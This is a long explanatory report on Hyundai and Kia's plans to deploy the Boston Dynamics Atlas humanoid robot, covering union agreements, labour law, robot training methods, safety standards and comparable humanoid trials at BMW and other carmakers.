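The members approved the deal on 31 August, with 19,183 of the 31,166 voters (61.55%) in favour. The yes votes came from 48.4% of the whole membership, as more than 8,000 members did not vote. 헤럴드경제 미주판's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026) reports that the deal is worth an estimated 40.84 million won per member. The vote covered the whole package, so the 38% who voted against it may have objected to the pay, the weak wording on robots or something else.

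### Kia's agreement without a strike

Kia's union wanted a bonus equal to 30% of the company's operating profit, according to Lee's *Hyundai Motor, Kia, GM Korea on verge of strike* (2026). It also asked for a body to protect workers as AI spreads. The talks broke down at one point, but Kia and the union reached a deal on 25 August, the same day as Hyundai. 헤럴드경제 미주판's *어려움 함께 극복” 기아 노사, 2026년 임단협 잠정합의안 도출…6년 연속 ‘무분규’* (2026) reports that this was Kia's sixth year in a row without a strike.

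That conflicts with Carscoops' *Hyundai Workers Go On Strike For The First Time In A Decade*, which reports that Kia employees walked off the line on 21 August. The Korean Metal Workers' Union held a joint strike at about 50 sites that day, and Carscoops may have assumed that Kia's factories were among them.

Kia's workers received the same base pay increase and cash bonuses as Hyundai's, along with 47 Kia shares. They may have benefited from the strikes at Hyundai without losing pay themselves, because the two companies' settlements tend to follow each other.

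Kia and its union also signed a separate agreement on job security, which commits them to respond together to "future industrial transition" and to try to keep employment stable. The passage quoted in the Korean report does not mention robots, AI or Atlas, and neither that report nor the one on the vote mentions the body the union had requested. "Industrial transition" could cover robots, but it could equally mean the change to electric cars, which have fewer parts and so need less assembly work. A promise to try to keep employment stable would also be hard to enforce.

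Kia's union members voted on 28 August in separate ballots on pay and on the collective agreement, which covers other working conditions. The figures below come from 헤럴드경제 미주판's *기아 노사, 임단협 최종 타결…6년 연속 무분규 이어갔다* (2026).

| Ballot | For | Against | Share of voters in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 14,409 | 8,027 | 64.1% |
| Collective agreement | 14,178 | 8,190 | 63.1% |

About 91% of Kia's 24,710 union members took part. The results were too similar to suggest a separate revolt over job security.

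### What Korean law lets a union bargain over

Korean unions can bargain over pay, hours and other working conditions. For many years, courts treated decisions such as restructuring a business as matters for management. Unions could negotiate over the effects on workers, but a strike to stop the decision itself was generally illegal.

An amendment that took effect in March 2026, widely known as the Yellow Envelope law, expanded the lawful grounds for strikes to include management decisions that affect working conditions. Darth Sahara's report describes these as decisions that could significantly change the conditions of work. Using robots to replace the people who sequence parts would plausibly qualify. It is less clear whether a union can bargain as soon as a company announces such a plan, or only once the union can show which jobs will change.

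A right to bargain requires the employer to negotiate in good faith and allows the union to strike if talks and mediation fail. If the two sides still do not agree, the company can go ahead unless a collective agreement requires the union's consent. Hyundai's union could therefore enforce its January warning only if a binding agreement required its consent, and the published terms of the August settlement do not include that requirement.

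Korean labour law does not give the union bargaining rights at the Metaplant or West Point, because American subsidiaries run both plants and US law covers their workers. The union could still try to bargain over the effects in Korea of moving production to Georgia. It could also strike in Ulsan to pressure the parent company, but it has no legal power to keep Atlas out of an American factory.

This makes Georgia an easier place for Hyundai to start, though the company has not given that as a reason, and the Metaplant's software and new equipment would make it a sensible choice anyway. In July, Hyundai said it would discuss any expansion to other sites with workers' representatives. That commitment matters most in Korea, where a strong union can hold the company to it.

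### The position of workers in Georgia

No union is known to represent production workers at either Georgia plant. Under US law, a union gains the right to bargain if most workers in a group choose it, usually in a secret ballot. The employer must then negotiate over pay and conditions, including, at a minimum, the effects of new technology on jobs. If workers at West Point have no union, Kia can bring Atlas into the plant in 2029 without negotiating with them as a group.

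The United Auto Workers (UAW), the main union in the American car industry, began a campaign in late 2023 to organise non-union factories, including Hyundai's. It won a vote at Volkswagen's plant in Tennessee in April 2024 and lost one at Mercedes-Benz in Alabama the following month. Georgia's governor, Brian Kemp, joined five other Southern governors in publicly opposing the campaign. The UAW has not run a campaign about Atlas in Georgia like the one in Korea.

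Little is known about what the plants' workers think of Atlas. Fred Smalls, a Metaplant worker quoted by AJC, said his training had "brought out the confidence" in him, but he was not talking about humanoids. The lack of open protest is weak evidence that workers welcome the robot, since they have no union to speak for them and nobody has yet worked beside it every day.

New employees were often startled when Spot, the robot dog, walked up to them, so time with Spot became part of their training. "You can't have people screaming on the factory floor," said Susan Williams, who runs the programme. Atlas is 1.9 metres tall and will handle heavy parts, so workers will probably need at least as much time to get used to it.

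Williams works for Quick Start, a training organisation funded by the state of Georgia since 1967. Quick Start runs a 90,000-square-foot training centre, opened in November 2025, beside the Metaplant. Recruits learn to identify parts and use tools before they practise assembly. The centre also offers courses in programming robots, working alongside them and maintaining equipment. Georgia is spending $21.5 million on Quick Start and its seven centres this year. Williams says Kemp calls the organisation the state's "secret weapon" for attracting employers.

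These courses could help some workers move into technical jobs when Atlas arrives. So far, though, they cover the machines already in the factory, and neither Hyundai nor the state has said how many places it will offer to people whose jobs the robot takes over. Workers would also need much more training to maintain a humanoid than to work safely beside one.

### The jobs promised to the state

The training centre was part of a $2.1 billion incentive package Georgia used to attract the Metaplant. In return, Hyundai promised the 8,100 jobs on the campus by 2031, or about $259,000 in public support per job.

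Hyundai employed just over 3,800 people on the campus at the end of 2025 and still had to add about 4,300, which gives it a reason not to let Atlas reduce employment too quickly. If robots fill 500 positions that people would have held, Hyundai has to create 500 jobs elsewhere on the campus to reach the same total.

But the promise concerns the number of jobs and does not guarantee any particular worker's job, so Hyundai can keep the promise while moving work from assembly to the battery factory or to robot maintenance. The promise also does not cover Kia's plant at West Point, where it is unclear how many of the existing workers Kia will still need after 2029.

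AJC reports that Hyundai plans to hire more than 1,000 additional assembly workers at the Metaplant as the factory adds shifts. Stubbs, the plant's chief administrative officer, dismissed the idea of a factory run entirely by robots as "a sci-fi fantasy in a lot of ways". His forecast is credible for the next few years, but a growing factory can hire more people even as robots reduce the number it needs for each car.

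### Would Atlas take the hardest work and create new jobs?

Hyundai presents Atlas as a way to help workers. In its January announcement, published by Boston Dynamics (2026), the group calls its approach "human-centered". Leggett (2026) reports in *Korean labour union sounds jobs warning over humanoid robots* that the robot would take on riskier work and reduce physical strain. Jang Jaehoon, the group's vice chairman, told reporters in Las Vegas that introducing robots would also "create new types of work related to them".

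The claim about strain is plausible, because sequencing involves bending, reaching and lifting hundreds of times a shift. Roach, the head of general assembly at the Metaplant, told AJC that Hyundai mainly automates tasks that strain people because they are heavy or repetitive.

However, the plan starts Atlas on sequencing, which is easier for a robot, rather than on the most dangerous jobs, and leaves heavy loads until later. In the early years, Hyundai will choose tasks at least partly because Atlas can manage them. Some sequencing jobs may suit older or injured workers who can no longer keep up with the line. If robots take those jobs first, the remaining workers could have harder jobs on average.

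Injury records would be the best test of the safety claim. The companies could publish injury rates for the jobs Atlas is due to take, and compare them with rates in the same area a few years later. Large American factories already have to report yearly injury totals to the federal safety agency, OSHA, but a plant-wide total would hide changes in one department. The claim would look weak if Atlas mostly took jobs with few injuries, or if injuries rose because people had to keep pace with the robots.

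The promise of new jobs is harder to reconcile with the reason for buying the robots. Atlas saves money only if it cuts wages by more than it costs to buy and run, including the pay of the people who operate and repair it. If 20 robots working three shifts did the work of 30 people and needed five technicians, the factory would have 25 fewer jobs. Keeping the same number of jobs would require 30 technicians, and the robots would then save no labour.

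Automation could still create jobs elsewhere, such as in the factories that make the robots and their actuators. If it lowers the group's costs, the group could also sell more cars and hire more people to build them. But a sequencing worker in West Point or Ulsan gains little from a job at a robot factory in another state or country, and the technical jobs inside the plant may go to people with different training.

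Hyundai has not said how many operating and maintenance jobs it expects for every 100 robots. That ratio, together with the number of production workers per car, would show whether Atlas creates as much work as it removes. Data on how many displaced workers moved into the new jobs, and whether their pay rose or fell, would also help. In Korea, counting dismissals would miss most of the effect, because more than 2,000 people leave Hyundai's production lines each year anyway and the company can choose not to replace them.

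## Training Atlas for factory work, June to December 2026

Atlas is learning its first factory jobs at the Robotics Metaplant Application Center (RMAC), on the Metaplant campus near Savannah. The centre began pilot operation in June 2026 and full operation on 22 September, according to Lee. Trainers there are teaching the robot to prepare parts for delivery and sequence them.

### Inside the training centre

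The centre is laid out much like part of a car factory, with car bodies, parts shelves and workbenches. Boston Dynamics showed it in a documentary released on 30 September and made with Hyundai Motor Group and Bloomberg Media Studios. The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026) describes Atlas stopping in front of a car, bending at the waist and lifting a wheel and tyre with both arms. The robot also moves parts from a workbench and works around a car alongside another Atlas, while researchers nearby watch their monitors.

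These scenes show more varied tasks than the roof rack work of 2025. But the companies chose what to film, and a few successful lifts are little evidence of how often the robot drops a wheel. Lifting a wheel is also much easier than fitting it to a car.

Hyundai's announcement did not include the number of robots or trainers. Those numbers matter because Boston Dynamics wants to collect millions of hours of data within five years. If each trainer records 1,500 hours a year, collecting two million hours would take about 270 trainers five years. Most of the data will therefore have to come from robots that already work on their own, or from sources such as simulation.

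설 (2026), in *[정의선 취임 6년] ②공장 안에선 아틀라스, 도로 위에서는 자율주행 AI*, reports that Atlas's training also draws on factory data from Hyundai's innovation centre in Singapore, to help it identify parts and plan routes. In May, Hyundai Motor Group appointed Alpesh Patel, formerly of the consultancy McKinsey, to lead its software-defined factory programme. The group wants to use the programme's software to design Atlas's workstations and collect data from its work, according to 최 (2026), in *'로봇 3만대 시대 준비'⋯현대차그룹, 로봇 사업 체계 구체화*.

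In 2027 the centre will move to a new building, about ten times as large, on the same campus. The extra space would let trainers set up several tasks at once and run more robots side by side. Boston Dynamics also wants to explore work for other industries there, including logistics, aerospace and food production.

Kia's slides listed a second proof of concept for 2026, but the companies have not announced a task or result for it. It may be part of the work at the training centre, where Atlas was still learning and testing car factory tasks in mid-November, according to The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026).

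### How Atlas learns a sequencing task

Boston Dynamics trains Atlas mainly through demonstrations instead of programming every movement. If engineers programmed each movement for taking steering wheels from a rack and putting them in a cart, for example, the program would fail when a wheel lay at an unexpected angle or a plastic bag covered the rim. Scott Kuindersma, the company's head of robotics research, told CBS that the switch to demonstrations explains much of the recent progress, The American Bazaar reported.

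A trainer first does the job by controlling the robot. According to eWeek's *Boston Dynamics’ Atlas Humanoid Robot Enters the Factory Floor* (2026), trainers use virtual reality controls or suits that record their movements. A headset can show the trainer the view from the robot's cameras, and when the trainer reaches for a wheel, Atlas reaches too. The robot's software keeps it balanced, so the trainer can concentrate on the task. IT之家 also reports that trainers at the RMAC control the robot this way.

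Meanwhile, a computer records the camera images, the positions of the joints and the movements the trainer asked for. Someone adds a short description, such as "put the wheel in the first slot", and removes poor examples. The trainers should also record some mistakes and how to correct them, because a robot trained only on perfect grasps has no example to follow when a wheel slips.

Engineers then train a neural network on the recordings. Given the images, the joint positions and the instruction, it learns to predict what the trainer did next. It usually predicts a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, because choosing each movement separately tends to make a robot hesitate or jerk.

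One method, flow matching, trains a network to turn random noise into one plausible movement instead of predicting the average of all the examples. The average would not work because if half the trainers reach around the left side of a post and half around the right, the average path goes straight into the post.

Let *a* be the recorded movement, *ε* random noise of the same size and *o* what the robot observes. During training, the computer picks a number *t* between 0 and 1 and mixes the noise with the movement:

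x = (1 − t)ε + ta

The network *v* then has to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the recorded movement. Training reduces the squared error

‖v(x, t, o) − (a − ε)‖²

When the robot works by itself, it starts with fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in a few steps until it has a complete movement. Depending on the noise, the robot may go around the left or the right of the post, but it rarely hits it.

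Engineers test the trained network, called a policy, from many starting positions, with different wheels, lighting and packaging, and count the failures. If Atlas often misses wheels on the bottom shelf, trainers record more examples there and train the policy again. 최 describes the same cycle at the RMAC, where data from successes and failures go back into the AI model before the improved robot returns to work.

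Testing takes longer as Atlas becomes more reliable. If it makes *n* picks without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing at that confidence level that it succeeds at least 99.9% of the time takes about 3,000 picks in a row without a failure, or seven and a half shifts at 400 picks each. Repeating that for 16 tasks would take one robot 120 shifts. Retraining a network can also cause new errors in tasks it previously did well, so engineers need to repeat at least some of the tests after each update.

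### What large behavior models have achieved

Boston Dynamics works on these methods with Toyota Research Institute (TRI), a laboratory owned by the carmaker. In August 2025 they published *Large Behavior Models and Atlas Find New Footing*, which describes a single network that controls the whole robot. A large behavior model is a policy trained on many tasks together, so what it learns from one can help with another.

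The network had 450 million parameters, which is small compared with the language models that run chatbots. It took in images from the cameras in Atlas's head, the positions of its joints and a written instruction, and produced target positions for the hands, grippers, torso, neck and feet. Each prediction covered 48 steps, or 1.6 seconds. Atlas usually carried out the first 24 steps, or 0.8 seconds, before the network took in new images and made another prediction.

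In the main demonstration, Atlas unpacked parts for Spot. It took legs from a cart, folded them and put them on a shelf, then pulled out a bin and filled it with face plates. It then turned round and emptied another container into a large cart. When a part fell on the floor or a researcher closed the lid of a bin, Atlas adjusted and carried on. Engineers could run the policy at 1.5 to 2 times the speed of the original demonstrations without much loss of performance.

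This task is close to sequencing, because the robot had to recognise parts, pick them up and put each in the right place. But the test took place in a laboratory with familiar parts, and the companies described what Atlas could do without publishing a success rate for the whole job.

TRI's own paper, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), has much better measurements. The researchers trained policies on about 1,700 hours of robot data and compared them with policies trained on only one task. They ran 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. In the real trials, the operator did not know which policy was controlling the robot, so the operator's preferences could not influence the result.

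Training the policies on many tasks before adapting them to a particular job made them more successful and more robust. They also needed only a third to a fifth as much data to learn a new task. Without that adaptation, the results were mixed.

For Hyundai, this suggests that the tenth sequencing task should take much less effort to teach than the first, but not that Atlas could start work at an unfamiliar rack without training. The test robots were pairs of arms on fixed stands, which do not have to balance or walk, so the reduction may be different for a humanoid.

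The TRI researchers also warned that many robotics papers use too few trials to distinguish a real improvement from luck. The 90% figure from the 2025 Metaplant trial may also be based on too few attempts to rule out luck.

Practice on the real robot can improve a policy further. In November 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence published *π\*0.6*, a paper about a vision-language-action model that learned from demonstrations, people's corrections and its own attempts. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robots made espresso, folded laundry and assembled cardboard boxes, and one kept making coffee for 13 hours.

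If Atlas started with a 10% failure rate and improved at the same pace, one halving would leave 5%, and reaching 0.1% would take almost seven. A centre where robots can practise every day makes that more feasible, but failures become rarer as the robot improves, so each round of improvement needs more hours of work to find them.

Hyundai can also have a person ready to help when Atlas gets stuck. Digital Citizen's *Boston Dynamics Unveils Production-Ready Atlas Humanoid Robot* lists three ways of running the robot: autonomously, by teleoperation or from a tablet. A remote operator could solve the problem and record the solution as a new training example. But the share of tasks completed would then overstate how well Atlas works on its own, so Hyundai would also have to count how often a person took over.

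### Reinforcement learning for balance and movement

Atlas learns much of its balance and whole-body movement in a different way. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries something, receives a score and gradually changes its behaviour to score higher. The score might rise when Atlas stays upright and follows the intended path, and fall when it stumbles or wastes energy. Formally, training looks for the policy that maximises the expected total

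r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each *r* is the score at one moment and *γ*, a number slightly below 1, makes later scores count a little less.

Nearly all this practice takes place in simulation, where falls don't damage a real robot. A computer running 4,000 virtual robots at normal speed produces 4,000 hours of practice in one hour. Engineers vary the floor's friction, the load's weight and the motors' delay so that the policy does not depend on one set of conditions. They then copy the policy to the real robot, a step called sim-to-real transfer.

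| | Learning from demonstrations | Reinforcement learning in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Source of practice | People steering the robot | The robot's own attempts in a virtual world |
| What engineers provide | Many good examples | A scoring rule and an accurate simulation |
| Main use in Atlas | Finding, gripping and placing parts | Balance and whole-body movement |
| Typical weakness | Situations missing from the examples | Differences between the simulation and reality |

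Simulation cannot replace the trainers because some materials, such as soft packaging, are hard to model. A virtual floor is fairly easy, but a torn plastic bag can fold and catch in many different ways. A trainer can pull the bag aside while the robot records the movement.

Boston Dynamics develops these skills with the Robotics & AI Institute, which is now run by the company's founder, Marc Raibert. In November 2026, Boston Dynamics released a video of Atlas with wheels in place of its feet. The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels* (2026) reports that the robot completed the jump on its first attempt after training in simulation. It also balanced on one wheel and learned to roll during a sideways dash.

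A first-time success suggests that the simulation closely matched the real motors and body. That should help Atlas catch its balance while holding a heavy part. The jump is no evidence that Atlas can choose the right part. Boston Dynamics called the wheeled robot a research platform and said it would not sell it.

### What Google DeepMind and Nvidia add

The methods above can teach Atlas a job, but someone has to collect examples for each one. Google DeepMind may be able to reduce that work with Gemini Robotics, a family of models that learn from text and images as well as robot data. According to an article on Boston Dynamics' *Media Coverage* page, these models should improve Atlas's perception, reasoning and tool use.

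A vision-language-action model in the family produces the robot's movements, and a separate reasoning model can break an instruction into steps and check whether each has worked. If a supervisor tells Atlas to "fill the cart for the next ten cars", the reasoning model could look up the order of the cars, detect that one rack is empty and request more parts. "Tool use" often refers to this kind of access to other software, so the term does not necessarily mean that Atlas will use physical tools.

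In September 2025 Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* that skills learned on one type of robot could work on another with a different body. If this also holds for Atlas, the robot could learn from data recorded on cheap robot arms and would need fewer demonstrations of its own. Boston Dynamics and Google DeepMind have not published results on transferring skills to Atlas in this way.

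Nvidia mostly supplies equipment for training and running the models. The product version of Atlas uses Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors*. Atlas needs an onboard computer because it cannot wait for a distant server when it starts to lose its balance. Hyundai also works with Nvidia on simulation, according to SightsIn Plus' *Hyundai to launch humanoid robot fleet in Georgia by 2028*.

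Nvidia and Hyundai extended their partnership in June 2026 after talks in Seoul. *Nvidia and Hyundai deepen their robotics push around Atlas* (Constantin, 2026) describes Atlas and a $5.9 billion "AI Valley" in Korea as the centre of the plan. More computing power will let engineers train larger models and run more simulations, but the training centre can provide data that computing power can't, such as how a Metaplant wiring harness behaves when someone pulls it.

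### Why assembly comes later

Atlas can see most of what matters in sequencing. It can look at a steering wheel, decide where to grip it and check afterwards that it is in the right slot. In assembly, the important part of the job often begins when two parts touch, and the robot's hands may block its cameras' view from that point.

The force of contact depends on how stiff the robot is and how far it is from the correct position:

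force = stiffness × position error

If an arm with a stiffness of 50 newtons per millimetre tries to move a part three millimetres too far to one side, it presses with 150 newtons. That is about the weight of a 15-kilogram object and could bend a clip or scratch a trim panel. An arm with a fifth of that stiffness would press with 30 newtons. But a soft arm also gives way when it has to push a connector firmly into place, so an assembly robot must change its stiffness during the job.

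The policy that Boston Dynamics and TRI described in 2025 received images and joint positions but no direct measurements of touch. It carried out about 0.8 seconds of movement before using new images. A plastic clip can snap into place, or break, in much less time than that. Faster control software underneath the policy can react to contact, but engineers still have to teach it to distinguish normal resistance from a jam.

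The demonstrations are also a problem, because a trainer who steers Atlas through a headset cannot feel a part resist unless the controls pass forces back to the trainer's hands. The trainer may therefore do a job less well through the robot than by hand, and the robot will learn from those clumsy examples. The product version's touch sensors could record the forces, and that data could be used to train later policies.

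On a moving line, the car's motion adds a source of error that Atlas doesn't face at a stationary parts rack. If 60 cars pass each hour and each takes up six metres, the line moves at ten centimetres a second, so a car travels eight centimetres during a 0.8-second movement. Atlas has to correct for that motion while fitting a part that may have less than a millimetre of play.

Atlas could still be doing assembly work by 2030 despite these difficulties. Specialised robot arms already fit some parts on moving cars, using purpose-built force sensors and cameras. Atlas has to do this with general-purpose hands while keeping its balance, and Hyundai wants it to learn many such jobs without a new machine for each.

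### The test in a semiconductor factory

On 17 November 2026 Boston Dynamics announced that the chipmaker GlobalFoundries would test Atlas at its main sites from early 2027. This will be Atlas's first customer test outside car manufacturing. The Korea Daily also gives a 2027 start in its article, although the headline says that Atlas has been "deployed" to a semiconductor factory and a caption describes the test as under way.

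Boston Dynamics and GlobalFoundries first want to find tasks that suit Atlas, then check what performance and safety the factory would require. They also plan some early training. They have not named the tasks or said how many robots will take part, which suggests the project is at an earlier stage than the work at the Metaplant, where Hyundai has already chosen sequencing as a task for Atlas.

Chip factories have strict rules on cleanliness and safety, and 최 points out that their equipment and pipes leave complicated routes for a robot. If Atlas bumped into a machine or dropped a container of silicon wafers, the damage could be very expensive. But the floors are level, and many containers have standard shapes, which should make them easier to grip than bags of car parts.

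GlobalFoundries has used Spot in Vermont for more than four years. Since April, two Spots in Singapore have covered about 900 kilometres and carried out more than 90,000 inspections of the equipment beneath the production floor. They completed 99% of their missions.

That is a good record, although reading gauges does not require a robot to pick anything up. GlobalFoundries can also use the record as a standard for judging Atlas.

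### Why an emergency stop does not make Atlas safe

A worker who sees a conventional robot arm about to hit someone can press an emergency stop. The controls cut power to the motors, and brakes hold the joints. The arm's base is bolted to the floor, so the arm stays where it is.

If Atlas loses power while standing, it may fall, because its legs have to make small corrections all the time to stay balanced. Brakes that lock the joints would not solve the problem, since a rigid robot with one foot in the air and a heavy part in its hands would topple.

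A simple calculation gives an idea of the danger. Treat Atlas as a rigid pole 1.9 metres tall that leans five degrees and tips over from its feet. It reaches the floor in about 1.3 seconds, and its top lands at

√(3 × 9.8 × 1.9) ≈ 7.5 metres per second

That is about 17 miles an hour. A real robot with limp joints would fold at the knees and hips and probably hit less hard. But it weighs about 90 kilograms, and a person standing beside it would have a second or less to get out of the way.

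The international standard for electrical equipment on machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled stop and then cuts it. Category 2 also brings the machine to a controlled stop but leaves the power on. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1.

Category 1 is the obvious choice for Atlas. The robot could put down its load, crouch or sit, and lose power only once it is too low to fall far. But this takes time and requires working motors, sensors and software. If a fault in one of those caused the emergency, the robot may not be able to sit down safely.

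Repairs raise the same problem. US rules usually require a technician to disconnect a machine from its energy sources before working on it. Someone must first lay Atlas down or hang it from a frame, and the technician must also deal with the energy stored in its batteries.

### Standards and US workplace rules

The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, came out in a new edition in 2025. It covers the robot and how a factory installs it, including how to protect people without a fence. The American industry adopted a national version, R15.06, the same year. Both were designed around arms on a stable base, either bolted down or on a mobile platform. Another American standard, R15.08, covers industrial mobile robots, but it also offers little guidance on a machine that falls when it stops balancing.

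The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for that case. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which includes robots on legs and those that balance on wheels. Boston Dynamics and its competitor Agility Robotics are both taking part. The standard was still a working draft in 2025. ISO standards commonly take about three years to write, so this one could be finished around the time Atlas is due to start at the Metaplant, or later.

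Hyundai may not have to wait, because ISO standards are voluntary in the United States unless a law or contract requires them. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, has no rule specifically for robots. It applies general rules on guarding machines and disconnecting them for repair. Employers must also protect workers from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. Georgia has no state safety agency for private workplaces, so these federal rules apply at both plants.

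Without a finished standard, Hyundai would have to show through its own risk assessment that Atlas is safe. That is harder than following an agreed set of tests, and a plant manager may respond by keeping people away from the robot. BGR's *Robots Are Taking Over The Human Labor Industry* describes Atlas's early training in a separate corner of the factory. A closed-off area for sequencing would also work in 2028, but it would take up space.

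### Detecting people nearby

Boston Dynamics intends Atlas to detect approaching people so that it can work without fences, but the company's sales sheet does not specify how the robot will react to them. Atlas might slow down, stop walking or sit, and each response would require a different amount of space.

The space needed is at least the distance Atlas could reach as it falls, plus the distance a person covers before the robot is in a safe position:

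distance = fall reach + walking speed × response time

This example assumes that Atlas can reach 2.3 metres if it falls with an arm stretched out, and that a person approaches at 1.6 metres a second, the walking speed safety engineers commonly use. If Atlas needs two seconds to detect the person and crouch, it has to start reacting when the person is 5.5 metres away. If it needs one second, the distance is 3.9 metres.

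Many factory aisles are narrower than that. If someone passes once a minute and Atlas stops for ten seconds each time, it spends a sixth of its shift waiting. Hyundai could route people around the robot or let it keep working at a slower speed while someone is fairly close. The company might also show that falls are rare enough to allow a smaller distance, but it would need good data on how often Atlas falls.

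The detector must also be extremely reliable. Safety systems on industrial robots often have to meet "performance level d", which means fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. At that limit, one robot would average a dangerous failure every 114 years of continuous operation, but a fleet of 25,000 would average one every 40 hours. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, since a person would also have to be in the wrong place at that moment.

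A neural network that recognises people in camera images is difficult to certify to this level, because engineers cannot test it on every posture, uniform and partial view of a worker. Factories therefore commonly use laser scanners with built-in self-checks, which stop a machine when anything enters a set zone. Scanners are easier to trust, but they cannot always distinguish a worker from one of the Metaplant's sleds.

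Before Hyundai can take down the fences, it will have to test Atlas around people who are not paying attention to it. The researchers who stand beside Atlas in the documentary know the robot and are watching for trouble, but a worker collecting a cart at the end of a shift may be tired, carrying something or looking the other way.

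## What humanoid trials at other carmakers show

The best numbers for judging Hyundai's 2028 date and Kia's 2029 date come from a BMW factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina. A humanoid robot loaded sheet metal there for much of 2025, and BMW and the robot's maker, the Californian start-up Figure, reported results. Tesla has released far less data about its robot, Optimus, but has announced more dates that have since passed.

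### BMW and Figure at Spartanburg

BMW and Figure announced their agreement in January 2024. In a first test that year, the Figure 02 robot put metal parts into fixtures for several weeks, according to BMW Group, and no Figure robots stayed at the plant afterwards.

After the robots came back, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote in February 2025 that a "fleet" was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. But a BMW spokesman said that only one robot worked at any time, and only outside production hours. Del Rey (2025), in *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI*, reports that the work moved into live production around March, still with one robot doing one job.

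In BMW's body shop, the humanoid robot Figure 02 took sheet-metal parts from a rack, walked to a welding fixture and put them in place. Conventional robot arms then welded them together. BMW chose the body shop because it was already highly automated and its staff had experience with new machines.

The table combines BMW's account of the trial with Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* and Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025).

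| Measure | Figure | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 2 | Assembly Magazine |
| Length of trial | 10 or 11 months | BMW (10), Figure (11) |
| Operating time | About 1,250 hours | BMW and Figure |
| Parts loaded | More than 90,000 | BMW and Figure |
| Cars | More than 30,000 BMW X3 | BMW and Figure |
| Required cycle | 84 seconds for three parts | Figure |
| Cycles with all three parts correct | Target above 99%, no result given | Figure |
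| Human interventions | Target of zero per shift, no result given | Figure |

BMW Group's trial of Figure 02 was over by late November 2025. Figure took the robots back and began retiring the model. BMW called the pilot a success and wrote that the move from the laboratory to the factory had gone faster than expected.

### What 90,000 parts amount to per hour

The robot handled 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, an average of 72 an hour, or one every 50 seconds. At three parts per cycle, that is an average of 150 seconds a cycle, well above the required 84 seconds.

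| | Average in the trial | At the required 84 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles an hour | 24 | 43 |
| Parts an hour | 72 | 129 |
| Parts in a ten-hour shift | 720 | 1,286 |

The robot's output was therefore about 56% of what the station would need at full speed. The robot may have moved faster than this suggests, because neither company defined operating time, and the 1,250 hours could include waiting for the welding arms or for a new rack of parts.

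Figure 02 contributed little to each of the 30,000 cars. Loading 90,000 parts in groups of three takes 30,000 cycles, or one per car, so the robot loaded about three parts for each. A car body at Spartanburg starts as 400 pieces of steel, according to BMW Group's page about the plant, so Figure 02 handled fewer than 1% of them.

BMW wrote that the robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. At that rate, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or 25 weeks, but a ten-month trial has roughly 210 working days. Figure reported "six months of daily runtime", which suggests that the robot worked full shifts for only part of the trial.

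The hours also limit what the trial can show about wear. If two robots shared them equally, each ran for about 625 hours. Metaplant managers want their factory to run around the clock by 2028, and a robot on that schedule would reach 625 hours in 26 days. Even in this short time, the forearm failed more often than any other part of the hardware, and Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model.

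Figure's target of placing all three parts correctly in 99% of cycles allows only about one misplaced part in 300. The 90% that Kia reported for the 2025 Atlas trial would mean 30 errors in 300, if it refers to picks. But Kia's number is a result rather than a target, and Atlas had the harder job.

### BMW's second task and second robot

BMW announced on 25 June 2026 that a newer robot, Figure 03, would start work at Spartanburg, according to eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI*. Its task is parts sequencing, the job Hyundai has chosen for Atlas. Torka writes in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* that this job is common in car factories and could be expanded.

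Figure 03 is the closest comparison for Atlas because the two robots share a task, but little information is available so far. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* calls the work a "first demonstration" and gives no speeds or success rates. In *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*, a BMW spokesperson told Automotive Logistics that the company was concentrating on validating the task and would not give a target number of robots. BMW was still finding out whether a humanoid could do this job nearly two and a half years after its agreement with Figure.

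Figure 03 works for four to five hours and then has to charge, so a second robot takes over. Atlas lasts about as long but can change its own battery. If the battery swap works reliably, Hyundai could run a sequencing station with one robot where BMW needs two.

BMW is also testing AEON, a robot from another supplier, Hexagon Robotics, at its plant in Leipzig, Germany. AEON is 1.65 metres tall, weighs 60 kilograms and has legs that end in wheels, according to The Next Web's *BMW Group brings humanoid robots to Germany* (2026). BMW first tried it in the factory in December 2025 and planned another test for April 2026 and a pilot for that summer. The pilot began in June in battery assembly and component production, according to dpa-AFX's *BMW erprobt humanoide Roboter in Produktion* (2026).

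BMW was preparing for wider use of humanoids at the same time, according to Autohaus' *Einmal beibringen, überall können*. Automotive Business' *BMW é mais uma alemã que aposta na manufatura robotizada* (2026) reports that by September BMW was developing software to train them from recordings of real work. Like Hyundai, BMW seems to have concluded that it needs its own system for teaching robots as well as the robots.

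### Mercedes-Benz and Tesla

In March 2024, Mercedes-Benz announced an agreement with Apptronik, a Texas robot maker. It wanted Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo, to bring parts to assembly workers and do simple quality checks. A year later, Mercedes bought a small stake in Apptronik and said it was testing Apollo in Berlin and in Kecskemét, Hungary. Employees taught the robots by teleoperating them, much as Atlas's trainers do. Fetching parts is close to what Hyundai wants from Atlas in 2028, and Mercedes, too, left assembly to people at first.

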